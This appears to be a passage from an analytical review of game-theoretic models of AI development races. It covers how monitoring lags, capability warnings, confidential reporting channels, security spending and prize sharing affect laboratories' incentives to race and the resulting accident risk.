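At a hazard of 0.12, two firms that deploy their models five periods late can't sustain restraint, but they could if they committed to revealing internal progress within three periods. One way to do this is to let an independent evaluator such as METR work inside each firm and track its unreleased models. This doesn't guarantee restraint, because a race remains an equilibrium at every lag.

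Existing commitments don't go this far. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model implies that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits that also reported how advanced each company's internal models were would come closer to what the pacing model requires.

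Faster detection can also make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop developing but can't restart, and that may doubt whether the other would ever stop. If a firm can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When the firms have moderate trust in each other's willingness to stop, a modest improvement in detection can remove the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement brings it back. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, so better detection doesn't help.

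### Warnings that speed up a rival

News of progress can also lead a rival to speed up. Ding models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning contains no technical instructions or performance results, so it leaks no capability. Defenders can use it to fix the weakness, which lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points in Ding's numerical example. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find such dangers, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude it is falling behind and bring forward its next training run, which raises the chance of an accident by 4 points.

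In the example, 70% of the laboratories that find this evidence are advanced. The rival gains from speeding up if there is more than a 60% chance that the sender is advanced. If every laboratory published what it found, the rival would speed up after every warning. However, an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it stays silent more often. In one case, advanced laboratories report 18% of their findings and the others report 28%. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory then falls to exactly 60%, the rival's threshold, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

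Ding proves that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it. The laboratory pays for the report and suffers from the rival's response, so it warns only if the warning prevents more danger than the response creates. It still warns too rarely, because it doesn't count the harm an accident would do to others.

Rewarding laboratories for warning can correct this, but only up to a point. The table gives the reward in the same units as the loss from a rival's response, which is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other.

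| Reward for a public warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

(The changes in risk are small because they are averages over all projects, and few projects lead to a warning.)

A confidential channel works better than a large reward. Suppose the reward is 3.25 and laboratories can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders. A private report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points, compared with 3 for a public warning. Some advanced laboratories switch to private reports, and the rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The overall reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 points.

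Ding's main illustration is from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work. Ding acknowledges that one can't tell from the public record whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published some performance results with the warning, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone. Another case is clearer evidence that laboratories react to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

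The two models disagree because firms learn different things in them. When both firms continuously reveal their progress, each can see that the other is not racing. From a single warning, a rival learns that it may be behind but could still catch up. Ding notes that the same warning would discourage a rival that thought the lead was too large to close. Knowledge of a wide gap has a similar effect in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues. To get the benefit of openness without provoking its rival, a leader could report its progress to an evaluator who tells the rival only whether the leader is keeping to the agreed pace. The rival would have to trust the evaluator.

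### How much a leader would spend on security

The race model lets us compare the value of security to the leader with its effect on the risk. In the race with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, suppose both teams know how well protected the leader is before they choose their precautions. The leader is sure to win, so its expected payoff is its safety level multiplied by the value of a safe win. With perfect security, its safety level and expected payoff are both 0.5.

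In the table, the winner loses all the value that others gain through prize leakage. The last column shows the most the leader would give up for perfect security, as a share of the value of a safe win.

| Leakage without security | Risk without security | Risk with perfect security | Most the leader would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, ρ = 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
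| λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| λ = 0, ρ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The leader would pay for security in all four cases, although in the last two security makes the race more dangerous. With ρ = 0.5, security has this effect whenever λ is below about 0.17. The leader still wants it then because, for the leader, the recovered part of the prize outweighs the small increase in risk.

Where security makes the race safer, the leader may buy too little of it. In the first row, the extra safety is worth 0.25 to the leader and 0.05 to the laggard, which also suffers from a disaster. If security cost 0.28, the leader would not buy it, even though it would be worth 0.30 to the two teams together. These values exclude the benefit to people outside the race, which is probably far larger.

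*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a single firm with no race and gives a rule for how much the firm spends to protect its AI. In this rule, k is the expected breach losses that the first unit of spending would prevent. If k is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing. Otherwise, it spends √k − 1 for every unit of AI it deploys. A firm that counts only its own losses and finds k = 0.9 spends nothing. If society's losses from a breach were ten times the firm's, k would be 9 for society, and the best amount for society would be 2 for every unit deployed.

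Security can also deter thieves. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to its protection first, and the attacker then decides how hard to look for a way in. A technically possible attack may not be worth attempting if the defender is likely to find the weakness first or repair it soon after the break-in. Fast repair also limits a successful thief to one ageing copy instead of continuing access. This kind of security mainly lowers λ, so it suits a leader that wants to reduce risk as well as protect itself. It will probably deter an intelligence service less than an ordinary criminal, because the service values the model more.

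A leader might even want to give away part of the prize. If half of the winner's advantage passed to the loser at no cost to the winner, the leader's safety and expected payoff would both rise from 0.5 to 1. If the winner bore half of the change, a safe win would be worth only 0.8, but safety would also rise to 0.8. The leader's expected payoff would then be 0.64, still more than the 0.5 it gets by keeping everything.

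The leader has to make this promise before the race ends, but it has a strong incentive to break it after winning. A laggard that expects this won't be reassured, so the leader can't add the precautions. The pact in Stafford and Trager's model avoids the problem because the leader shares throughout the race and never has to give up the final discovery. A promise to share the prize would need outside enforcement, such as the kind of binding contract Bova and colleagues study. Weak security needs no enforcement, but it usually raises λ as well as ρ.
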